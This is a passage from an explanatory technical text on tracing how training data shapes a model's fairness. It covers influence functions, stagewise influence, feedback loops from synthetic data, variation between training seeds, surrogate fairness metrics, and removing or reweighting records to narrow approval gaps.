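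MAGIC describes one particular run, with the starting parameters and data order fixed, so applying it to newly trained models requires averaging over several seeds. It also requires training to be smooth, meaning that slightly changing a record's weight changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard training recipes are not. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and begin the calculation from there, but then the data used in those first steps receive no score for their effect during those steps.

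### Measuring influence at one moment

TracIn, unrolling, SOURCE and MAGIC all produce a total for the whole run. Bayesian influence functions measure how an example affects the model at a particular checkpoint. Kreer and colleagues introduced a practical way to estimate them in 2025:

1. Load the checkpoint.
2. Take many small training steps with random noise added, along with a pull back towards the checkpoint, so that the parameters wander around it.
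3. After each step, record the losses on the two examples of interest.
4. Calculate the covariance of the two losses and reverse its sign.

influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

If the two losses rise and fall together, changes to the model that lower one tend to lower the other, so giving i more weight would lower the loss on j. A negative value therefore marks a helpful example, the opposite of TracIn's convention. In the five-number model at θ = 10, the halved losses on 30 and 20 are 200 and 50. At θ = 10.5 they are 190.1 and 45.1, and at θ = 9.5 they are 210.1 and 55.1, so the covariance is positive. If θ has a variance of 1/5, as Bayesian theory prescribes for these five numbers, the covariance is about 40. This matches the influence formula's prediction that removing 30 raises the halved loss on 20 by 40.

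The method does not invert a Hessian, so it works at checkpoints where training is far from a minimum. Its results depend on the size of the noise and the strength of the pull. Unlike EK-FAC, it needs no compute-heavy preparation, but each query takes more compute, so it is better suited to following a few hundred examples through many checkpoints than to scoring a whole dataset.

#### Sign flips and peaks

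In October 2025, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used these estimates to argue that a record has no single influence. Neural networks often learn in stages, moving from one kind of solution to another. Suppose that during such a move a share π of the probability lies on the new solution and the rest on the old one. The covariance then splits into two parts:

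Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within each solution + π(1 − π) × (change in ℓᵢ) × (change in ℓⱼ)

The changes are the differences in average loss between the new solution and the old. The second part peaks halfway through the move, when π(1 − π) is 0.25, compared with only 0.0475 when π is 5% or 95%. It can also reverse the sign of the influence. Suppose the covariance within each solution is 0.3, and the new solution lowers the loss on i by 2 but raises the loss on j by 1. When π is 5%, the influence is about −0.2, so i helps j. Halfway through the move, it is −(0.3 − 0.5) = +0.2, so i harms j.

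Lee and colleagues tested both predictions on a small network that learned the features of eight living things. Such a network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. While the network was learning what animals have in common, the dog helped it learn the sparrow. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the dog made the sparrow harder to learn, most of all as the two groups split. Retraining without the dog and comparing the losses throughout the run showed a similar pattern. The agreement would be weaker on a new problem, because the published comparison uses the noise settings that matched retraining best.

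A second experiment removed the dog for only 100 epochs, starting at a different point in each run, and added up the change in the loss on the cat over that window. Removing the dog increased this loss the most around epoch 3,000 and reduced it the most around epoch 6,000. The influence estimates reached their two extremes at the same times. For the sparrow, the critical time came earlier. The measurements cover only the window, so they do not show how much of the effect remained in the finished model.

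#### Timing in language models

Lee and colleagues then studied Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters and many saved checkpoints. They grouped words and symbols by their role in the text. Very early in training, learning opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but the two began to interfere as the model learned to tell them apart. Another group contained words that complete a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Maria Lopez", a model that has learned to continue such patterns, an ability called induction, will predict "Lopez" after the next "Maria". The influence of these words on one another began to grow after 128 training steps, peaked at about step 30,000 and then declined.

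One experiment tested whether timing matters in practice by training a model with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and quadrupling the weight of repeated patterns during one 500-step window. Every run used the same starting parameters and data order.

| Window with extra weight | Effect on learning induction |
|---|---|
| Before step 2,000 | delayed or prevented |
| Steps 2,000 to 2,500 | little change |
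| Steps 4,000 to 5,500 | faster, from about step 5,000 instead of 7,000 |

Adding more of the relevant data at the wrong stage of training therefore slowed learning. Each window had only one starting point, so some of the difference could be specific to that run, although the estimates from the unmodified model pointed in the same direction.

These experiments concern brackets and word patterns, and Lee and colleagues did not measure how the models treated groups of people. If unfair associations behave the same way, a subset's total influence over the run can be misleading. A subset that widens a gap by 0.05 early in training and narrows it by 0.05 later would have a total near zero, but if a bank stopped training early, its model would still have the wider gap. Comparing the subset's influence at several checkpoints would reveal both effects.

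### When a model's outputs train its successor

Complete retraining adds a slower feedback loop, in which errors from earlier models become part of the new training data. A bank that rebuilds its model every quarter may use the old model's decisions as labels for new applicants, and a developer may train a language model on web pages that earlier models generated.

Suppose 60% of applicants in group a and 40% in group b repay, and the model's only input is their group. If it labels each applicant with the more likely outcome, the next training set will show repayment rates of 100% and 0%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 100. If it instead draws each label at random according to the group's repayment rate, the rates stay near 60% and 40%. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) found more generally that how much bias grows is closely linked to whether a model's outputs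 behave like samples from its training data.

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) analyses a model that labels its own new training data while applicants adapt to its decisions. Under certain conditions, using the model's own labels for both groups leaves one group at a disadvantage until the model accepts everyone, when approval rates are equal but the decisions are useless. Drawing both groups' labels from a probabilistic sampler leaves the gap in approval rates unchanged in the long run. Using the sampler only for the advantaged group shrinks the gap at first, then reopens it in the other group's favour. In one simulation the gap was smallest at round 5, so an audit then would have given a false impression of lasting success.

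Generated examples can also crowd out rare groups, because generative models tend to sample from the densest parts of their training data. In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) therefore examined whether image classifiers become less fair when each generation's training set includes pictures from the latest generators. Their simulation mixes these pictures with the original photographs and filters out poor ones, as a careful developer might.

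Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, built chains in which each classifier was trained on its predecessor's labels and each generator on its predecessor's images. On the CelebA photographs, combining the two lowered accuracy by 15% and completely erased the minoritised group. Fairness could deteriorate even when the first dataset was unbiased. Choosing training batches that represented every combination of group and label reduced the harm.

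Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report the most detailed measurements for language models in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small public model, on 27,752 biographies spread evenly over 28 professions, had it write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the cycle five times. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of real biographies, so about half of the text was synthetic. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. They ran each version both by training the same model further in every round and by restarting from an earlier model and passing on only the text.

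In the bias test, the model chose between a person's true profession and a similar one. Each figure is the root mean square, in percentage points, of the 28 gaps between men's and women's true-positive rates.

| Rounds after the first training | Human text only | Continued openings, same model | Whole biographies, same model | Continued openings, restarted | Whole biographies, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
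| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap grew at first in all four synthetic versions but stayed between 11 and 13 points with human text, which is good evidence that the generated biographies caused the growth. Several existing differences widened. For example, when the same model kept continuing real openings, its recognition rate for female nurses went from 9 to 43 points above its rate for male nurses.

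The later rounds are harder to interpret. When the same model trained on whole biographies, the gap returned almost to its starting value. This was not a gain in fairness, because the model had become worse for everyone. Its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and it scored 24.6% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. Results for single professions also varied widely between rounds. With continued openings and the same model, the gap for physicians was 5 points in round 3, 44 in round 4 and 12 in round 5. Proskurina and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the size of the increase in any one version is uncertain.

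They also argue that bias appears before general ability declines. The first round with continued openings supports this, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. Later MMLU scores are a poor sign of damage from synthetic text specifically, because the score also fell to 34.6% in the model trained only on human biographies.

A biased source is harder to remove when each model is trained on labels produced by an earlier one. Suppose a prejudiced branch of a bank supplied records to the bank's first model, and that model labelled the data for the second. Deleting the branch's records before training a third model would leave their effect in the labels the first two models produced. To measure what the branch contributed, the bank would have to retrain the first model without its records, regenerate the labels and retrain each later model in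 turn.

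## Separating a subset's effect from the randomness of training

A neural network's trained parameters depend on the random seed as well as the data, so training on the same records with different seeds produces a distribution of parameters. Removing a subset of the records changes that distribution, but the difference between one run with the subset and one run without it also reflects random variation between runs.

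The randomness of training usually affects a model more than a single record does. Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets, one of them about census incomes. Changing the random seed almost always moved the parameters further than changing one training record. A subset of a thousand records should have a larger effect, but different parameters can produce the same decisions, so the relevant measure for tracing bias is how much fairness varies between runs.

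### How much fairness varies between runs

Ganesh and colleagues measured how randomness in training affects the average odds gap between men and women on ACSIncome, a task built from US census data in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a small network for 300 epochs, 50 times under each of three conditions. The gap differed widely between runs when both the starting parameters and the data order varied. It differed just as widely when only the data order varied, but much less when only the starting parameters did.

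They also tracked the gap from epoch 100 to epoch 300 and calculated its correlation between pairs of runs. The table gives the average correlation. Dropout switches off random units during training.

| Task and metric | Same data order, different starting parameters | Same starting parameters, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, average odds | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| ACSIncome, equal opportunity | 0.94 | 0.05 |
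| ACSIncome, statistical parity | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| ACSEmployment, average odds | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| CelebA photographs, average odds | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| ACSIncome with 30% dropout, average odds | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Overall performance varied much less than fairness, because the unstable predictions were concentrated in small groups. Women with high incomes, the smallest group in the ACSIncome data, were almost twice as likely as members of any other group to have their predicted class change at least once after epoch 100.

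The most recent batches had the most effect on fairness. When Ganesh and colleagues trained 1,000 checkpoints from different runs on the same sequence of batches, the checkpoints reached similar levels of fairness within one epoch, whatever their earlier training. In another test, they gave finished models one more epoch on the same records, but arranged the last batches to contain equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This reduced the gap about as much as established methods for making models fairer. Putting three low-earning women in those batches for every high-earning woman widened it. Since neither arrangement added or removed records, a branch whose records happen to fall in the last batches could look far more influential in one run than it is on average.

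The importance of recent batches also suggests a way to estimate the spread between runs from a single run. Each epoch reshuffles the data, so variation between epochs of one run should resemble variation between runs. Ganesh and colleagues compared the two distributions of average odds and found that their cumulative curves were never more than 0.07 apart. A statistical test detected no difference (p = 0.712). Checking 50 epochs of one run takes about a fiftieth of the compute of 50 runs. However, the test assumes independent measurements, and checkpoints from one run are not independent. The method also works only if data order is the main source of variation.

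Later research confirms that fairness can vary a lot between runs. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model with several seeds and several levels of audio compression, and measured how unequal its word error rates were across ethnic groups. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. For gaps across gender and age groups, compression mattered far more than the seed.

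All the runs began from the same released parameters, so the starting point could not have caused the variation. Turning off dropout left 78% of the spread between seeds, which is consistent with data order being the main cause. Training for three epochs instead of one made the spread 20% larger, as one might expect if the last batches have the most influence. Using more than twice as much training speech and making it more varied reduced the seed's effect but did not remove it.

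Data order is not the main source of variation for every measure, though. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that changing only the starting parameters gave CIFAR-10 accuracy a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, almost the same as the 0.160 from changing everything. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, data order alone reproduced 51% of the spread in a quality score, against 67% for the starting parameters and 77% for the random noise used in training. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that batch composition added less noise than starting parameters to the estimated influence of single images. None of these results concerns fairness between groups, but they give good reason to vary both data order and starting parameters rather than rely on the epochs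 of a single run.

Fixing the seed may not make training repeatable, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained models 16 times with identical data, settings and seeds. For one model trained on CelebA, the statistical parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. In another case, the disparity was 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in a repeat, on either side of a 20% threshold used in a US legal case. Rounding mattered much less in *The FID Lottery*, where the intended random choices caused most of the variation.

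### Comparing distributions instead of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed making the whole distribution the object of study, an approach they call distributional training-data attribution. They define a record's distributional influence as the difference between the distributions of some measured quantity with and without that record, and the definition extends naturally to subsets. The difference can take several forms:

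- Mean influence is the change in the average over many runs.
- Variance influence is the change in how widely the runs differ.
- The Wasserstein distance measures how far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two equal-sized sets of runs, sort each set, pair the lowest values, then the next lowest, and so on. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference within the pairs.

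Suppose the bank trains a network four times on all its records, four times without branch 1 and four times without branch 2.

| Training data | Approval gaps in four runs | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 0.18, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22 | – | – | – |
| Without branch 1 | 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Without branch 2 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 | 0 | +0.006 | 0.063 |

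Only branch 1 matters if we judge by the mean. But the Wasserstein distance is larger for branch 2, because without its records the bank might get a model with a gap of 0.10 or one with a gap of 0.30. A bank that plans to train only one model should consider that risk as well as the average.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same disagreement when they fitted networks to a set of points on a graph. Removing the 30th point changed the average prediction at a chosen test position the most. Removing the 31st changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, which gave it the largest Wasserstein distance. This is probably because the 31st point had kept the curves from different runs close together in a region with little other data. The few records of a small group could likewise keep a model's predictions for that group consistent between runs, though this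 experiment did not test fairness.

One method estimates, without retraining, how a measured quantity would be distributed across models trained without the subset. It trains several models on all the data, uses unrolled differentiation or an influence function to calculate how removing the subset would shift each model's parameters, and compares the quantity before and after adding those shifts. In a test on concrete-strength data, the predicted distribution was closer than the original to the distribution for models actually retrained without the subset.

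### Influence functions without a single minimum

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived the influence formula without assuming a single minimum by starting from unrolled differentiation with random batches. They showed that if a run settles at any local minimum θ, the estimated shift from removing record k approaches

(1/n) H⁺ ∇ℓₖ(θ) + a shift along flat directions

Here H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian. It divides by the curvature in directions where the loss is curved and sets components along flat directions to zero, so it exists even when the Hessian has no inverse.

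The tiny network that outputs v × max(0, w × x) illustrates why many minima need not be a problem. Suppose it trains on two records with x = 1 and targets of 5 and 7. Any positive w and v with a product of 6 minimise the average squared error. The formula gives these estimates for removing the record with target 7:

| Minimum that training reached | Shift in w | Shift in v | New output for x = 1 |
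|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2, v = 3 | −0.115 | −0.077 | 5.51 |
| w = 6, v = 1 | −0.014 | −0.081 | 5.50 |

The parameter shifts differ, but both runs predict almost the same new output. True retraining would give 5. The estimates fall short because removing one of two records is a large change.

The proof still requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace and training to converge quickly enough near a minimum. It also requires that the removed record's gradient not point along a flat direction and that nonzero curvatures not be arbitrarily small. In the concrete-strength test, the correlation between the unrolled estimates and the influence functions rose to about 90% late in training. The shift along flat directions, which influence functions miss, had little effect on the predictions.

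In a second argument, the final parameters are treated as a random draw in which settings with lower loss are more probable. Changing the subset's weight in training changes the distribution of these draws. For small changes, as the probability concentrates on the settings with the lowest loss, influence functions become the best way to shift draws from the old distribution so that they resemble draws from the new one.

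Neither argument implies that an influence function can predict the model a particular seed will produce. Removing a record moves later records into different batches, and small differences can then grow until the run ends at a different minimum. Training models in pairs with the same seed may therefore remove less noise than hoped. Giving records zero weight instead of deleting them keeps the batches aligned, but small differences can still grow.

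Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that influence functions had marked as harmful. Accuracy improved more when they chose the images by average influence over ten models than when they chose them separately for each seed. Averaging over many seeds also revealed a clear correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing single records, which noise had hidden in individual runs.

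Seed noise also lowers the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, split each retrained model's output into the average for its training subset and a random part that depends on the seed. If λ is the variance of the random part divided by the variance of the averages, and R is the number of runs per subset, then for an ordinary correlation

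measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The typical value of λ was 3.43 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for a language model trained on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for one that matched questions to sentences. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues correct for this by training two models per subset, estimating the seed variance from the differences between them, and subtracting its contribution. With this correction, they reproduced the usual five-seed score using two to five times fewer retrainings.

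### Influence as a hypothesis test

An average can also hide how often an effect occurs. Suppose removing one record always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) points out that both records have the same mean influence. Someone who retrains once should remove the first record, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from removing the second.

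One approach defines a subset's influence by how easily an observer could tell, from a measured quantity such as the loss, whether the model's training data included the subset. The observer may conclude that the subset was missing when it was present, with probability α, or that it was present when it was missing, with probability β. Requiring stronger evidence before concluding that the subset was missing lowers α and raises β. The curve showing this trade-off describes the influence completely, but ranking subsets by their curves would be awkward.

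Panda and colleagues therefore use a version of the central limit theorem. Training consists of many similar steps, and as their number grows, the trade-off approaches that between two bell curves of equal width. One number then describes it:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so the size of μ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. If α is 5% and β is 20%, μ is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. If removing a branch lowers the average gap by 0.04 and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, the distance is 2. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an observer would then fail to detect the removal in about 36% of models trained without the branch.

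Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings. The f-INE algorithm estimates it from checkpoints of one run:

1. At each checkpoint, measure how well the gradient of the test example lines up with the gradients of a random batch that includes the subset.
2. Do the same for a random batch that excludes it.
3. Subtract the corresponding signal from a second, auxiliary model, to reduce the correlation between checkpoints.
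4. Treat the two sets of measurements as samples from the two distributions, try every threshold for telling them apart, and keep the largest μ.

Both models train on the subset throughout, so the algorithm's result is only a proxy for the effect of removing it. Taking the largest μ over all thresholds will also tend to exaggerate small effects.

In the main experiment, Panda and colleagues added biased instructions, 50 about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion, to a clean set of training examples for Llama-3.1-8B. The sample answers about Biden began with facts and ended with criticism. After training, the model gave 40% more negative answers to multiple-choice questions about Biden and 60% more to those about abortion. They then ranked all the training examples by their influence on these answers.

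The top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn that averages the gradient similarities. A random ranking would place 20% there. One subtler example, a story in which Biden remembers his childhood with hints of cynicism and division, ranked in f-INE's top tenth. LESS gave it a score close to zero because its gradients aligned strongly with those of the test questions at only a few checkpoints.

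f-INE's scores for the same example also varied less between runs, with an average coefficient of variation 64% lower than for LESS, although this comes from only three runs. Its advantage was much smaller in a test on mislabelled handwritten digits, where f-INE and TracIn performed about equally well. Finding planted instructions doesn't show how much the model's answers would change if someone removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained it.

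### Has the gap really narrowed?

Suppose the bank's neural network has a statistical parity gap of 0.20 when trained on all the records and 0.16 when trained without one branch's records. Earlier runs suggest that the gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 between seeds. The difference between two independent runs has a larger standard deviation, √2 × 0.02 = 0.028, so 95% of pairs of models trained on identical data would differ by less than 1.96 × 0.028 = 0.055. The fall of 0.04 is within that range, and about one pair in six would differ by at least that much by chance.

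With R runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages shrinks to σ × √(2/R). If the true effect is d, the number of runs of each kind that gives an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is roughly

R = 15.7 × (σ/d)²

For σ = 0.02 and d = 0.04, this gives four. The bank needs a few more because it has to estimate σ from the same small set of runs. The last column of the table allows for this by using the standard t-test.

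| Standard deviation between seeds | Difference needed between two single runs | Runs of each kind to detect a fall of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.055 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 0.083 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 0.111 | 17 |

The bank should therefore train 12 models, six with the branch and six without. If the average gaps are still 0.20 and 0.16, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 0.014 to 0.066. That is good evidence that removing the branch narrows the gap, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. Estimating it to within 0.01 would take about 31 models of each kind.

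Larger spreads do occur in practice. The CelebA model whose parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% had a standard deviation of 0.029, even with a fixed seed. Ginjala and colleagues apply the same 2.77σ rule for single runs to their speech models, but warn that a spread estimated from six runs gives the required number of seeds only to an order of magnitude. Researchers also have to measure the spread again for each training recipe. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) found that comparing bias-reduction methods under one standard setting can hide trends that appear with other batch sizes, learning rates and model designs.

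Testing all 20 branches this way would produce one false alarm on average, even if none of them affected the gap. The errors are also linked if every comparison uses the same six full-data models. If those models happen to be unusually unfair, removing any branch will seem to help. The bank can guard against both problems by using new seeds to retrain models with and without the branches that looked influential the first time.

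More seeds cannot make up for a small test set. With 100 borrowers from each group, a measured gap of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.07 as an estimate of the gap among all borrowers. Some of this error cancels when the bank tests both kinds of model on the same people, but the rest remains however many models it trains. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty from the choice of recordings fell to a ninth of its former size, while the spread between seeds barely changed.

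## From a parameter shift to a change in fairness

A parameter shift becomes an estimate of bias when an analyst multiplies it by the gradient of a fairness metric. The result is the fairness influence, the estimated change in the metric from removing or reweighting a record or subset:

fairness influence of S ≈ ∇F(θ)ᵀ × parameter shift

Suppose only two of the bank's parameters matter, the weights on income and on debts. The approval gap rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the income weight and falls by 0.2 for each unit added to the debt weight, so the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). Removing a branch would shift the two weights by (−0.1, 0.05). The estimated change in the gap is

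0.5 × (−0.1) + (−0.2) × 0.05 = −0.05 − 0.01 = −0.06

and the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.14. If removing some other branch shifted the weights by (0.2, 0.5), the parameters would move nearly five times as far, but the gap would stay the same, because 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.

The shift can come from retraining, unrolling or any other method. If it comes from an influence function, the loss gradients are computed on the records in S, and ∇F is computed on the people for whom the bank measures the gap.

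### Why approval rates need a smooth substitute

The bank's held-out data contain 100 people from each group, so the approval gap can only change in steps of 0.01. A fall of 0.06 could mean six fewer approvals in group a. Between steps, the slope of the gap is zero, so the formula would give every record a fairness influence of zero.

Researchers get around this with a smooth substitute for the metric, which they usually call a surrogate. The most common one replaces each yes-or-no decision with the predicted probability p:

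smooth gap = |average p in group a − average p in group b|

For equal opportunity, the averages cover only people who repaid.

Another substitute is the covariance between group membership and the classifier's raw score, an idea that goes back to Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*. The raw score is the weighted sum before the model converts it into a probability, and the bank approves anyone whose score is above zero. With z = 1 for group a, z = 0 for group b, and s for group a's share of the people, the covariance works out as

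s(1 − s) × (average score in group a − average score in group b)

The factor s(1 − s) is the same for every training record, so with two groups the covariance ranks records in the same order as the difference in average scores.

A substitute can show a gap between groups even when the model treats everyone identically. In *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, Wang, Wang and Liu (2022) used one that adds up the scores in one group, subtracts the scores in the other, and divides by the total number of people. If one group has 150 people, the other has 50, and everyone scores 1, the result is (150 − 50)/200 = 0.5. In their test on Adult, a set of US census records, they avoided this problem by balancing the groups first.

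### When the substitute and the true gap disagree

Two small examples, each with three applicants per group, show how far apart the numbers can be.

| Predicted probabilities in group a | Predicted probabilities in group b | Gap in average probability | Gap in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.30 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

In the top row, the model approves two people from group a and none from group b, but the substitute shows no gap. In the bottom row, the substitute shows a gap that affects nobody's loan, and an analyst relying on it would look for the source of that gap. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg, 2020) showed that the same problem arises when engineers train models to satisfy a substitute. For many of the substitutes in use, a model could meet the requirement and still be surprisingly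 unfair.

Raw scores distort a fairness measure more than probabilities do. An applicant with a score of 8 counts eight times as much as one with a score of 1, though each gets one loan. Converted to probabilities, those scores become 0.9997 and 0.73. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls the mismatch the surrogate-fairness gap and links it to people far from the decision boundary. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) proposes a substitute that is zero for everyone the model rejects and levels off at 1 for people it approves. On artificial data with two features, this substitute followed the true parity gap more closely than older ones did.

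Using probabilities also helps tracing because it makes the gradient of the smooth gap depend mostly on borderline applicants, whose decisions could change. When an applicant's raw score changes slightly, the predicted probability changes in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the threshold but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Using raw scores would give a confident approval as much weight as a borderline one.

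Estimates of how removing a single record changes the smooth gap can be very accurate. In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) retrained models without each record in turn and compared the actual and estimated changes in the statistical parity gap. The correlations were close to 1 for logistic regression and for the last layer of a small neural network. Keeping the network's earlier layers fixed avoids most of the difficulties that influence functions have with neural networks. An analyst still has to count real decisions at the end, because an estimate that is accurate for the smooth gap can be poor for the approval gap.

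### Why the gap must come from held-out people

Suppose the bank trains a large network that fits its training labels perfectly, approving exactly the borrowers in the training records who repaid. Its true-positive rate is 1 and its false-positive rate is 0 in both groups, so there is no gap in error rates to trace. Its statistical parity gap equals the difference in recorded repayment rates. Retraining without one branch would produce another network that fits the remaining labels perfectly, so comparing the two networks on their training records would not show how the branch affects new applicants. The CelebA network that made almost no mistakes on its training pictures came close to this case.

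Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, found that calculating fairness influence on a held-out validation set gave better results than calculating it on the training data. To test whether the repair has narrowed the gap, the bank also needs a third set of people, who played no part in the training or in the choice of records to remove. If it chooses records by how much removing them narrows the gap among 200 people in the validation set, its choice will partly fit peculiarities of those 200. For one dataset, Sattigeri and colleagues used 50% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 30% for the final test.

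Group membership enters the formula only through ∇F, so the analyst doesn't need to know the group of anyone in the training data. *FairIF* (2022) uses this to choose weights for the training records when only the validation set has group labels. This could help a lender that recorded its customers' ethnicity only in a small survey.

### What removing and reweighting records achieved

Sattigeri and colleagues used fairness influence to repair finished models without retraining them:

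1. Calculate every training record's influence on the smooth gap in the validation set.
2. Rank the records that widen the gap, with the most harmful first.
3. Add the estimated parameter shifts from removing the top k records to the model's parameters.
4. Increase k until the gap in the validation set stops shrinking.

Removing harmful records only up to the best number, k, worked better than removing all of them. Removing them all should help most in principle, but the linear estimates get worse as more records are removed.

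They tested the method on three datasets and measured the parity gap on test data. On Adult, where a small network predicts whether someone earns a high income, the gap between men and women fell from 0.18 to 0.01. On records of Californians' public health insurance, the gap between white and black people fell from 0.22 to 0.01. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people had marked as toxic or not, the gap between comments that mention Muslims and other comments fell from 0.17 to 0.03.

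In a more detailed test on CivilComments, the method reduced the parity gaps of five classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, from between 0.23 and 0.27 to between 0.01 and 0.09. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments, fell by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. That is a noticeable loss, because they had started at only 57.5% to 59.3% and guessing gives 50%. When the method targeted gaps in error rates instead, balanced accuracy rose slightly for two of the five classifiers.

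These results are better evidence that the repair works than that the tracing does. The method's approximation of the inverse Hessian has the wrong scale, so Sattigeri and colleagues chose the scale that gave the smallest gap on the validation set. They showed that moving the parameters in the direction indicated by the flagged records makes a model fairer, but not that a model retrained without those records would have a gap of 0.01.

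Wang and colleagues removed the training examples with the least influence on fairness, kept those with the most, and retrained. They used a one-feature case to show why this can help. In that case, the low-influence examples lie near the decision boundary, and giving them less weight moves the boundary to a point where the groups' approval rates differ less. They then pruned three datasets this way and trained new models with a penalty on unfairness.

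- On Adult, keeping between 20% and 40% of the data gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. With less than 10%, the gap grew again.
- On CelebA, where the model predicted whether a person was smiling, the gap between men and women shrank steadily as they removed more pictures, but accuracy dropped sharply once less than 20% remained.
- On Jigsaw, another set of toxic comments, the gap also shrank, but with less than 20% of the data the model could no longer make useful predictions.

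Random pruning with the same penalty left a large gap on Adult, so the choice of examples mattered. However, the experiment gives little evidence about which records caused the bias, because the most influential ones stayed in the data.

#### IFFair

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids smooth substitutes by estimating how removing each record would change each group's total loss. It flags records whose removal would benefit the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged one, or harm it less. An optimiser then gives each flagged record a weight between 0 and 1, changing the weights as little as possible while meeting targets for fairness and accuracy. Finally, the method retrains the model with the new weights.

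The table shows their results for a neural network on seven datasets, published in December 2025.

| Data and prediction | Groups | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, good credit | age | 0.135 | 0.040 | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | race | 0.160 | 0.084 | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| MEPS, use of medical care | race | 0.116 | 0.071 | 85.2% | 85.2% |
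| LSAC, passing the bar exam | sex | 0.039 | 0.029 | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Communities, violent crime | race | 0.432 | 0.382 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Adult, high income | sex | 0.193 | 0.173 | 84.2% | 84.1% |
| Bank, subscribing to a product | age | 0.007 | −0.006 | 96.9% | 96.8% |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The gains were uneven, and the table doesn't show the variation between seeds, so changes as small as the one for LSAC could be noise. In the Bank data, the gap stayed almost the same size but switched to favour the other group.

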